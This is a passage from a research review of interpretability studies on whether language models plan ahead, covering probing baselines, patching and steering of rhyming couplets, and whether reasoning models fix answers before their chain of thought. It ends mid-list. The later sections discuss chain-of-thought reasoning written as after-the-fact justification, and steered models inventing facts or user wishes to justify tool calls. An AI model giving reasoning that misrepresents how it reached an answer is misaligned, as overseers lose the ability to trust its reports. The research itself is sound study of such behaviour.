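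The natural check is to train a classifier on the same labels using only the words of the prompt. A common choice is TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are four possible animals, so guessing is right 25% of the time, and that the text classifier reaches 60% and the probe 65%. The probe beats the text classifier by only 5 points, though its 40-point lead over guessing would look like evidence of planning if reported alone.

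*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires a probe to beat both a text classifier and always guessing the most common label before it counts as evidence of information inside the model. The score to report is the probe's margin over the better of the two.

The probe's 5-point lead still isn't necessarily evidence of planning. The prompt determines the hidden states, so a strong enough text classifier could always match the probe, and the size of the lead depends on how weak the text classifier is. "The dog chased the fox" and "the fox chased the dog" have the same word counts, but a hidden state can represent who chased whom. The probe may do better simply because hidden states capture the prompt's meaning better than word counts do.

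If the probe does no better than the text classifier, that wouldn't rule out planning either. A model might plan in its middle layers to mention a fox because the prompt mentions a henhouse, and the text classifier would predict the fox just as well. The comparison tests whether the probe's success is evidence of planning, but it provides little information about whether the model plans.

Dong and colleagues describe a related problem they call first-token shortcuts. If a model has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, a probe can predict "oui" by detecting that the first token will be French. They therefore define planning as encoding a property that the next token does not reveal. Their multiple-choice prompts asked for an explanation before the answer, and they discarded stories that named the animal in the first two words. These steps prevent the next token from revealing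 the answer, but a probe can still infer it from the prompt.

They also take transfer between datasets as a sign that the probes found something general. Transfer does rule out quirks of a single dataset, but the probes could still be relying on problem length, since longer problems need more steps in any maths collection. Their other argument is that the signal must come from learned computation rather than simple correlations in the input, because it builds up through the layers. But working out a question's topic or difficulty also takes several layers, so the build-up doesn't show whether the model is planning its response or only understanding the question.

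### Length, with a text baseline

In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) used linear probes to predict response length in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across five datasets of ordinary questions, the probe's average error was 57 to 88% of the error from always guessing the median length. They ran the text comparison on Llama-3.1-8B with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

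| Predictor | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Same guess for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Text only: prompt length and word counts | 50.5 |
| Linear probe at the last prompt token | 42.3 |
| Typical spread from random sampling | about 30 to 35 |

The text classifier improves on the constant guess by 8.2 tokens, half of the probe's 16.4. The last row, estimated by generating ten responses to each prompt, shows how accurate any prediction made at the prompt can be, given random sampling. The probe covers about 69% of the distance from the constant guess to the upper end of the range in that row, and the text classifier 34%. The half of the probe's gain that the text classifier doesn't match could come from a better estimate of how hard the problem is, or from something closer to an outline of the solution.

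Probes can easily predict response length in two artificial counting tasks. When the prompt asked the model to count down from a given number to zero, the error for Llama fell from 150 tokens to 5, because the number in the prompt fixes the length. Probes trained on the counting tasks did not beat the constant guess in any of 22 tests on ordinary questions. Probes trained on ordinary questions transferred to other datasets in 29 of 44 tests.

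*LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, uses probes to predict a response's final length from the state at the first generated token. It interprets a high correlation as a sign that the model "has formulated a global strategy" for the response. This interpretation calls for caution because, if the prompts contain the requested length, a probe could do well by recovering that length from the state.

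Merzouk and colleagues also trained probes on states from every position in a response to predict how many tokens remained. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, these probes beat a countdown from the estimate at the end of the prompt by more than a token. A probe trained on states from the middle of a response can therefore get updated information about the response's length from them, which makes it more plausible that the training data explains Dong and colleagues' mid-response dip.

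With one Qwen model, the probe's estimate rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", as models often do before correcting a mistake. The researchers caution that the probe may simply have learned that a lot of text usually follows that word.

### Correctness, with a text baseline

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used probes on the prompt's hidden states to predict whether a model would solve maths and coding problems. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen solved problem above a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the better of their two baselines, a TF-IDF classifier and the length of the question.

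| Model and task | Better text baseline | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, maths | .64 | .84 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | .73 | .68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, low reasoning effort | .68 | .78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, medium effort | .63 | .70 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, maths, high effort | .58 | .64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, coding | .83 | .81 |

Success means a correct greedy answer for the Qwen models, a correct majority vote of five answers for GPT-OSS, and at least one correct answer in five for the DeepSeek model. The researchers conclude that their probes substantially outperform surface features. That holds for most of their maths results, but the text baseline does better in two rows here. One of the three maths test sets has only 30 questions, so gaps of a few points on it may be noise.

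A probe that predicts failure is more likely to be detecting that the question is hard than that the model plans to get it wrong. The same study supports this reading. On about 4,000 competition problems with difficulty ratings based on students' results, probes recovered the human ratings with a rank correlation of .83 to .87, but recovered the model's own success rate less well, at .40 to .64. The human ratings reflect the question and don't depend on the model's response. The probes also detected something specific to the model, since they predicted its failures better than the human ratings did.

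The signal weakens as the model reasons for longer. When GPT-OSS's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, the probe's correlation with the model's success rate fell from .58 to .40, even though the model solved more problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that the length of the written reasoning increasingly follows how hard people find a problem rather than how likely the model is to fail. Sampling more text before the answer also leaves more room for chance to affect the result, which would reduce how well even the best probe at the prompt could predict it.

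*Why2Speak* reports a similar result for the decision of whether a model should intervene. Probes applied before the model starts its written reasoning beat a TF-IDF classifier only modestly.

### Control tasks and the size of the probe

Alongside a text baseline, which checks where the information comes from, researchers can use a control task to check whether a probe succeeds because of its own capacity to learn labels. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. Researchers train the same probe on meaningless labels, and if it does almost as well on those as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the hidden states.

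Merzouk and colleagues ran this control for the probe that counts remaining tokens on GSM8K. The real probe had an average error of 34.5 tokens. The error rose to 66.5 when the probe was trained on randomly shuffled labels and to 67.6 when the labels were shuffled within each response, both close to the 70.2 of a constant guess. So the probe depends on the true match between states and labels. But shuffling also breaks any link between a question's difficulty and the length of its answer, so a probe that read only difficulty would pass this control too. A control task therefore cannot replace a text baseline.

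Linear probes can do little computation of their own, but they can have many weights. Merzouk and colleagues' main probe reads all the layers at once, which for Llama-3.1-8B means 33 states (counting the embeddings) of 4,096 numbers each, or about 135,000 inputs. The GSM8K training set has 7,473 questions. With far more weights than examples, the prompt-end probe could fit almost any labels in its training data, so only its results on new questions are informative.

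Dong and colleagues varied the size of their probes and found that accuracy stopped improving at 8 to 32 hidden units, depending on the property. They see this as evidence that the patterns are prominent in the hidden states. Probes this small are unlikely to solve the task themselves, but the patterns they detect could still be the topic of the prompt.

Larger probes can also do worse. For GPT-OSS at high reasoning effort, Lugoloobi and colleagues' nonlinear probe raised the AUROC for majority-vote success from .64 to .76, but on the competition problems its correlation with the success rate was only .11, compared with .40 for the linear probe.

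### A stronger text baseline

Word counts are a weak baseline to compare with a hidden state. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a stronger one, a commercial Google model that turns whole passages into vectors. Four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 500 stories. Another AI system marked the main events and noted whether each event changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world.

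Every story began from the same prompt, "Write a long story", so the state at the end of the prompt was the same for all of them. The researchers instead placed their probes at the end of each event, where the stories already differed, and predicted the types of the events to come. For at least the next four events, the probes did better than predictions based on the overall frequency of each type. They beat text-only predictors, which saw the same story so far, only for the next event, by 4 to 9 points of average precision on a scale of 0 to 100.

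Jung and colleagues suggest that a story's characters and conflicts limit what can happen several events later, and that these limits are visible in the text. The hidden states add more accessible information about the next event. The researchers stress that a better text predictor might close this gap between the text and the hidden states too. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also points to a short range. Its probes of written reasoning on twelve tasks found mainly information about the immediate next steps, with at most a coarse early signal of the final answer.

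These researchers differ in what they call planning. Jung and colleagues say their results are compatible with planning as a set of loose constraints, but that the information need not come from a dedicated planning computation. Merzouk and colleagues avoid the word "plan" because their probes don't show that the model uses its estimate of the remaining length. Dong and colleagues use the word in their title, but leave causal tests of whether these representations influence the text to future work.

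## Whether changing a hidden state changes later words

To test whether a model uses the information that probes find, researchers change a hidden state and see whether the later words change. Most of this work uses rhyming couplets. The last word of the first line limits which word can end the second, typically about eight tokens later, and a pronouncing dictionary is enough to check the rhyme.

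### Patching and steering a couplet

Take the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," which a model might follow with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, paired it with the same line ending in "fear" and used activation patching to find out which hidden states carry the rhyme. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the "fear" version and save the hidden state at one layer and position, for example layer 33 above the line break.
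2. Run the model on the "fright" version and overwrite the state in the same cell with the saved one.
3. Let the model write the second line, repeat this with random sampling, and count how often the line rhymes with "fear".

The prompt still contains "fright", so if the model now writes lines that end in "appear" or "near", the state in that one cell must have influenced the ending. Suppose attention had copied the sound of "fright" into the column above the line break, but no later column read it there. A probe on that column would predict the rhyme well, but the patch would not change it.

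A patch can change only what the model computes from the patched state. Replacing the state after layer 33 changes the higher layers in the same column and the keys and values they store for later columns, but the keys and values of layers 1 to 33 still come from the original text. A patch near the bottom of the column above "fright" replaces almost everything that later columns can read from that position, so it is nearly the same as editing the word in the prompt. Any model that can rhyme should respond to that edit, whether or not it prepares the rhyme in advance.

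Steering adds a vector to a state instead of replacing it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, built their vectors from averages. For a given layer and position, they averaged the hidden states over 85 first lines that end in one rhyme family, such as "-ing", and over 85 that end in another, such as "-ight". The steering vector is the difference, slightly enlarged:

$$s=1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{-ight}}-\bar h_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

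If the "-ing" average were (1, 0) and the "-ight" average (0, 2), the vector would be (−1.5, 3). Adding it to a state of (1.2, 0.1) gives (−0.3, 3.1), which lies a little beyond the average "-ight" line.

Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, completed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues treat these as two separate abilities, as do Hanna and Ameisen (2026) in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. In forward planning, an earlier state causes a particular later word or kind of word. In backward planning, the same state also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits.

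### Rabbit, habit and green

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's feed-forward steps. The transcoder has 30 million units called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "rabbit". The researchers traced which features activate which others to form hypotheses about how Haiku produces a given word, then tested these hypotheses by strengthening or suppressing features in Haiku itself.

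Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and added a feature for "green", found in another poem, at each token in turn. This changed the final word only when done at the line break.

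The "rabbit" features also affected the word "like", three words before the end, by activating features that normally come before comparisons such as "like a", an example of backward planning in the sense above.

In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers added the "green" or "rabbit" feature at the line break, and the next line ended with that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," adding the "green" feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light". One of the published "rabbit" lines ends in "a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the animal as well as the word.

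Adding the "green" feature shows that later columns use information at the line break to choose the line's last word, and that this can override the rhyme. It doesn't show that Haiku had put such a word there itself. Suppressing "rabbit" is better evidence that it did, because this removed something the model had produced on its own.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed the features in the other half or the model doesn't always plan. They say their published cases are successes and that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Haiku's weights are private, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

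### The last word or the line break

Maar and colleagues studied the same question with simpler tools by steering 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, counting base and instruction-tuned versions separately. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Ma and Rui compared probes with patches at these positions in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the model's second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did much better than one at the first word of the second line. The gap grew with model size, from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma to 0.38 in the largest.

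As a control, Ma and Rui trained the same kind of probe on ordinary web and book text. At every layer, a probe looking eight tokens ahead in that text did no better than predicting from word frequencies. The rhyme is also about eight tokens from the line break, so the couplet result does reflect something specific to couplets. But the probe may only be recovering "fright" from the line-break state, which is enough to narrow the ending to "night", "light" and a few others. Ma and Rui raise this possibility, and patching can test whether later columns use the information the probe recovers.

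The table shows how often the second line took on the other rhyme after patching every layer at one position. Each entry is based on 100 sampled lines.

| Model | Patch above the last word | Patch above the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The rhyme can be decoded at the line break in all three families, but only Gemma-3-27B uses it there. In that model, the best single-layer patch at the line break was at layer 33 and redirected 63% of the lines. Patches above the last word worked in the early layers and lost most of their effect around layer 30. By then, attention has copied the rhyme to the line break, and later columns use the copy.

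Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. One of them gives about 99% of its attention weight to the rhyme word when it updates the line-break column. To isolate this route, they ran the original prompt with only the state above the rhyme word replaced and recorded what each head added above the line break. They then inserted these outputs into an otherwise normal run. The outputs of the five heads changed the rhyme in 57% of the lines, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. The outputs of randomly chosen heads and of the feed-forward steps had no effect.

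The model can also use sources other than the copy. Gemma 3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to only one of the last word and the line break, and it failed only when they blocked both.

The heads may copy a sound rather than a chosen word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma towards "night" rather than "light" at the line break. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma 3 27B, less than steering towards a whole rhyme family could. They also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night" and on the line break after such a word, but not on the line break that ends the couplet, where no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active on the rhyming words but not on the line break, which matches the steering results for Llama.

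### Does the line lead up to the rhyme?

A model can produce a good rhyme without planning it. It could generate most of the second line before selecting an ending, and use "fright" to find a rhyme just before the last word. To rule this out, a researcher has to show that the earlier words in the second line already lead towards the rhyme.

Maar and colleagues tested this by taking a finished second line, deleting its last word and the whole first line, and asking the model to supply the missing word. One such line, "And stood for years, enduring every", originally ended in "trick" to rhyme with "brick" in the first line. All the models chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. When the line had been written under steering, they chose words from the rhyme family the steering targeted about as reliably. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in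 models with at least 1 billion parameters.

Their results may be partly due to the topic of the line. A first line about darkness makes a second line about darkness more likely, which favours "night" or "light" at the end even if the model did not plan either word in advance. The steering result reduces this concern, though an average over 85 "-ight" lines could also carry a topic. Beating chance is also an easy standard to meet, and Maar and colleagues find weaker signs of planning in small models.

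Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used a transcoder to find rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line, then reversed those features and amplified the ones from another couplet. In the larger models, up to about 40% of the lines took on the new rhyme. Without any edit, the largest model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time. They then removed the last word from both the edited line and the original line, and let the model finish each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the edited line had been leading up to that rhyme, the model should have found it more often after the edited line, but it found it about equally often after both.

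They therefore report forward planning but little backward planning, and their account of the circuit explains why. The model writes the start of the second line with little preparation. As the end of that line approaches, features that detect this direct attention back to the end of the first line, and the rhyme features there activate similar ones in the current column. The heads that Maar and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B partly fit this account. They attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affect the next token only near the end of the second line.

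Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave Gemma-2-2B the carrot couplet that Lindsey and colleagues had used. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where they combined with features for the rhyme sound and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The researchers call this improvisation.

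Some larger Qwen-3 models prepare short phrases before writing them. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that a feature for an upcoming word was already active, such as one for "night" before the model wrote "in the night". When they added such features to the start of children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, and larger models did so more often.

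### One or two words ahead

Planning is easier to find when a later word determines the next one. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", the word "accountant" requires "an", so the network needs some information about the noun to predict the article correctly.

Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3's two smallest models always chose "a" in such sentences, while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Features for "accountant" were active before the article. Switching them off made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases where the model had failed, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither edit had much effect on sentences that needed "a". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the noun features matter most when the model has to overcome its usual bias toward the more common article.

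The "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" partly through other features that promote "an", since repeating the edit with all other features frozen made the effect much weaker. It might also raise the score directly, because its vector happens to resemble the one for "an" in the unembedding matrix.

Using a simpler method, Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 models. They steered at or next to the question mark of questions that call for nouns such as "eye" or "heart", and the share of "a" and "an" shifted to match the noun they steered toward. The noun itself changed less reliably. When a question strongly suggested one noun, steering toward the other raised its rate only part of the way to normal.

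Changing the article could itself change the noun, since "heart" can't follow "an". Maar and colleagues examined a related problem in Gemma 3 27B, using questions such as how many keys remain when four of seven are lost. For this question, the model normally continues "Now there" with "are 3", but steering towards the answer 1 produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers instead typed "is" into the prompt, the model never wrote "1", so the steering vector must have carried information about the number as well as the verb. This is a single favourable example, and across the test set steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

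Nainani and colleagues looked for the same kind of dependence in code, with stricter criteria. A feature had to point to a specific later token, and suppressing it had to change the next token, change at least one token in between and remove the later token from the text. In one of 60 programming tasks, Gemma-2-2B wrote code to sort a list by its second element, which has index 1 in Python. Suppressing a feature for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma that introduces the sorting rule, and "1" never appeared.

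This is consistent with planning, but once the bracket is closed there is no place for a "1", so any edit that removed the comma would also have removed the number. The evidence that the feature concerns "1" is mainly the list of words it promotes, which the researchers obtained with the logit lens. By their criteria, the model switches between planning and improvising, sometimes from one token to the next.

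### Edits next to the answer

A successful edit is little evidence about later text if it is made immediately before the word it changes. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the Haiku experiment on two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word, which should rhyme with "about". Jacopin suppressed the "-out" features and added one for "around" at each token of the prompt in turn. The probability of "around" was 0.457 when the edit was at the final token and about 0.00000005 when it was at any other token.

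The first version of the paper called that final token the planning site. A correction in July 2026 withdrew this description after further experiments showed that the same edits at the line break had no effect in these models. The sharp peak therefore shows only that a feature for a word can make the model write that word next.

In Jacopin's experiments, activation patching and five other methods failed to produce the target word, although Maar and colleagues had steered models just as small. Jacopin intervened at the final token and required one particular word to become the model's top prediction. Maar and colleagues could intervene earlier, at the last word of the first line, and needed only a word from the right rhyme family.

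*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses the Jacobian lens, introduced earlier, to edit hidden states. The method measures how much of a state lies along the lens vectors of two words, then swaps the two amounts and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and Claude said "Soccer". When they swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" at every token, Claude said "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) takes this as evidence that what the lens shows influences the model's output and doesn't only track it.

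The researchers then measured which part of a concept's representation drives the answer. They took the state before the model's response to a prompt such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They split the resulting vector into a part they could build from 16 lens vectors and a remainder, and rescaled everything to the same size. They counted a swap as a success if the new word started outside the model's ten most likely outputs and moved into the top five.

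| Vector used in the swap | Share of the concept's variance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vector for the word itself | not applicable | 88% |
| Part built from 16 lens vectors | 6–7% | 59% |
| Remainder | about 93% | 5% |

Lens vectors are defined as directions that make a word more likely, so the 88% partly follows from that definition. The last two rows are more informative. They show that most of what distinguishes a concept in the hidden state has almost no effect on which word the model outputs, even though a probe might well detect it.

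The sport test concerns only the next token, because the model names the sport immediately after the state that the lens reads. One couplet tests something closer to planning. After "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The swap changed "coming" to "morning" before the model reached the rhyme, so the state for the last word influenced the word before it. But this is only one example, and it shows the model looking ahead only about as far as it does when choosing between "a" and "an".

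Other swaps show that the same information can matter for one task and not another. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its hidden states while it read the question. When the question asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, although "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in both tasks. The language it writes in evidently depends on some other part of the state that the swap didn't change.

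### Why the studies disagree

The studies seem to contradict each other on whether small models plan, but they edited different positions and required different changes.

| Study | Position edited | What had to change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Line break | Last word and the words before it | Planning features in about half the poems |
| Maar and colleagues | Best position, usually the last word of line one | Rhyme, and a line that leads back to it more than chance | Planning in all 23 models |
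| Hanna and Ameisen | End of line one | Rhyme, and a line that makes it easier to reach | Later word yes, words before it hardly |
| Ma and Rui | Last word and line break | Rhyme | Line break matters only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Nainani and colleagues | Any earlier token | Next token, a token in between and the target word | None in the couplet, some in code |

Maar et al. and Ma and Rui both found that Gemma 3 27B uses the line break and that the Qwen3 and Llama models barely do. But Maar et al. count a successful edit at the last word of the first line as evidence that the model has represented its plan, while Ma and Rui describe the same behaviour as the model depending on the rhyme word throughout.

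Ma and Rui's description seems better for most open models. A hidden state at "fright" that represents "-ight" matches both the word already in the text and the rhyme to come, so editing the sound can't separate information about the first line from preparation for the second. Edits to particular words can separate them, which makes "rabbit" and "habit" in Haiku stronger evidence than a change of rhyme family. Both words rhyme with "grab it", so the rhyme alone can't explain why suppressing one of them changed the middle of the line.

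Model size is only one factor. Hanna and Ameisen find that planning increases with model size in the Qwen-3 family. But steering at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B, while patching there does almost nothing in Llama-3 70B. Ma and Rui leave open which feature of Gemma's architecture or training explains the difference.

### What an edit can get wrong

Edited states may be unlike any that the model produces in normal use. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied features by −3 and 7, settings they found by trial. A large enough edit can also damage the text. In one of Nainani and colleagues' coding examples, suppressing a feature for the word "for" produced code that wouldn't run. The researchers labelled such cases "can't say" because either removing a plan or breaking the model could make a later word disappear.

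When Jacopin replaced the whole state at the final token, the score of the model's natural choice fell by 9.72 logits, a huge drop, but the model never produced the intended word. Ma and Rui used two controls to test whether this kind of disruption alone could explain their results. They replaced the state above the last word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, and almost no lines took on the target rhyme. Their successful patches therefore depended on what the inserted state contained.

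The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 lines sampled from each, and lines from the same pair aren't independent evidence. The 63% for Gemma-3-27B is an average over pairs that range from 40% to 90%, and its confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. The interval for the share recovered by the five heads extends past 100%. Steering vectors averaged over 100 lines per rhyme family gave the same qualitative result, redirecting 85 to 95% of lines at the line break, so the effect is probably robust, though its size is uncertain.

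Failed edits are harder to interpret. If two positions hold the same information, changing one may have no effect, because later columns can still read the other. Maar and colleagues suspect that some information bypasses the line break in this way even in the Gemma models, which would explain why steering there works slightly less well than at the last word. The near-zero result for Llama at the line break shows that a new state there can't outweigh the original rhyme word, but later columns may still read the line break. One could test this by patching the line break while blocking attention to the last word, and comparing the result with a run that only blocks attention to the last word.

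## Whether reasoning models settle an answer before they write their reasoning

A reasoning model is trained to write a chain of thought before it answers, so thousands of tokens may separate a question from its answer, compared with about eight between the line break and the rhyme in a couplet. If the model had already settled its answer by the end of the question, the chain of thought would be a justification written afterwards, and readers would learn little from it about how the model reached that answer. Researchers have tested this with both probes and interventions, and their results conflict.

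The claim is that the final answer, or the decision to call a tool (to use outside software such as a search engine), is already in the hidden states before the first reasoning token. The weak version is only that a probe can predict the answer from those states. The strong version is that those states fix the answer, so the reasoning makes no difference to it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between an answer being available and the model having committed to it. An answer is available at some point in the reasoning if the model gives it when stopped there. The model has committed to that answer if it also gives it at every later stopping point. An answer available at the start can therefore still change.

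### Answers read at the end of the prompt

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gave yes-or-no questions to five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. These models follow instructions but have no special training in long reasoning. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they saved the hidden state at the colon. From 500 training questions, they computed the difference between the average states before "yes" and "no" answers and used it as a probe. They also deleted the reasoning from 50 correct responses per task, or replaced it with a version that implied the wrong answer, and counted how often the answer changed. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B.

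| Task | Accuracy without / with reasoning | Probe AUROC | Answer changed, reasoning deleted | Answer changed, wrong reasoning inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87% / 88% | .999 | 2% | 70% |
| Judging social behaviour | 90% / 89% | .996 | 0% | 18% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 78% / 89% | .956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65% / 90% | .878 | 20% | 38% |

The probe does best on tasks where reasoning doesn't improve accuracy, such as spotting the anachronism in a sentence about a man with an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. In all five models, it scores lowest on logical deduction, between .69 and .88.

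In the sports row, the probe predicts the final answer very well from the prompt, with a score of .956, yet deleting the reasoning changed half of the answers. A high probe score therefore evidently doesn't guarantee that the answer is fixed. This result for Gemma 2 9B is an outlier, since deletion changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. In the anachronism row, the model doesn't need its reasoning to answer, but it usually follows a misleading argument that replaces that reasoning.

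Cox and colleagues think the hidden state represents a general concept, such as implausibility, that is enough to determine the answer, rather than a stored message such as "my answer is A". When they multiplied the probe's direction by the unembedding matrix, the top words for the anachronism task included "impossible". Their interpretation seems right, and it makes the result less surprising, because the hidden state then represents a fact about the question, namely whether the sentence is odd.

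*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning models decide to call a tool before they write their reasoning. It uses two models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. In each example, the model gets a user's request and a list of tools, and must decide whether to call one. Linear probes on the hidden state just before the first reasoning token predicted this decision with an AUROC above .90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above .95 in three. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUROC dropped, but it returned to nearly 1 by the end.

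Some of the probe's score may also reflect cues in the prompt. In When2Call the list of tools can be empty, and a probe can predict "no call" by detecting the empty list rather than a decision. The BFCL test combines one collection where the tools fit the request with another where they don't, so a probe only has to detect the mismatch. A classifier trained on the prompt's words, the baseline that earlier probing studies used, would show how much of the score comes from such cues.

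### Steering the decision

Both groups then steered the models along the probe's direction. Esakkiraja and colleagues report that this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows flip rates at the strongest setting, each measured on 100 test examples.

| Model | When2Call, call to no call | When2Call, no call to call | BFCL, call to no call | BFCL, no call to call |
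|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning switched off | 18% | 29% | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, with reasoning | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so the effect depends on the vector's direction, not only its size. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen normally explained that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it wrote reasoning that led to setting the volume to 100. Two AI judges compared the steered and unsteered reasoning. Of the 58 When2Call cases where Qwen switched to a call and the judges agreed, they found invented facts or user wishes in 53.

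These results show that the direction influences the decision, but not that the decision was settled before the reasoning, because the researchers added the vector while the model processed the prompt and again at every token it generated. The vector could have worked by pushing each sentence of the reasoning a little towards a tool call. Qwen's second row fits this explanation, because the vector flipped fewer decisions in all four tests when the reasoning was switched off. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, the vector should have worked about as well without it.

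Cox and colleagues steered every token after the prompt, including the answer, and acknowledge that part of the effect may come from steering the answer token directly. Their vector flipped more answers than random vectors of the same length in every combination of model and task. A steered model might justify calling a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible by claiming that he is a basketball player. In other cases it stated correct facts and then drew the opposite conclusion, which suggests that the steering didn't work only by changing the reasoning.

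Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS 20B. The probes were much weaker than in the chat models on every task except anachronisms, where AUROC still exceeded .9. Steering had a negligible effect on the answers, even for anachronisms. They suggest that a reasoning model's answer depends more on the tokens it has written, which would make sense for a model trained to reach correct answers by writing out its reasoning. The steering method might also explain the negligible effect. Either way, their strongest evidence for early answers comes from models that aren't reasoning models.

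Other studies of tool use find that researchers can change the model's choice before it writes the call. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports switching the model from one tool to another in 56 to 78% of tool pairs held out from the main analysis, across eight models. According to *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), the decision whether to call any tool seems to form in the middle-to-late layers. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) traces that decision to a bias towards calling, which comes from the standard text around the request, and to the meaning of the request, which can suppress the bias. These studies concern how the network makes the choice, and none shows that a long chain of thought would leave it unchanged.

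### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answer through the whole chain of thought in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions that mostly test recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning they compared three ways of predicting the final letter:

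- An attention probe, which learns which of the tokens so far to weight most and combines their hidden states.
- Forced answering, which cuts off the reasoning and makes the model answer at once.
- A second language model that reads only the text so far and may decline to guess.

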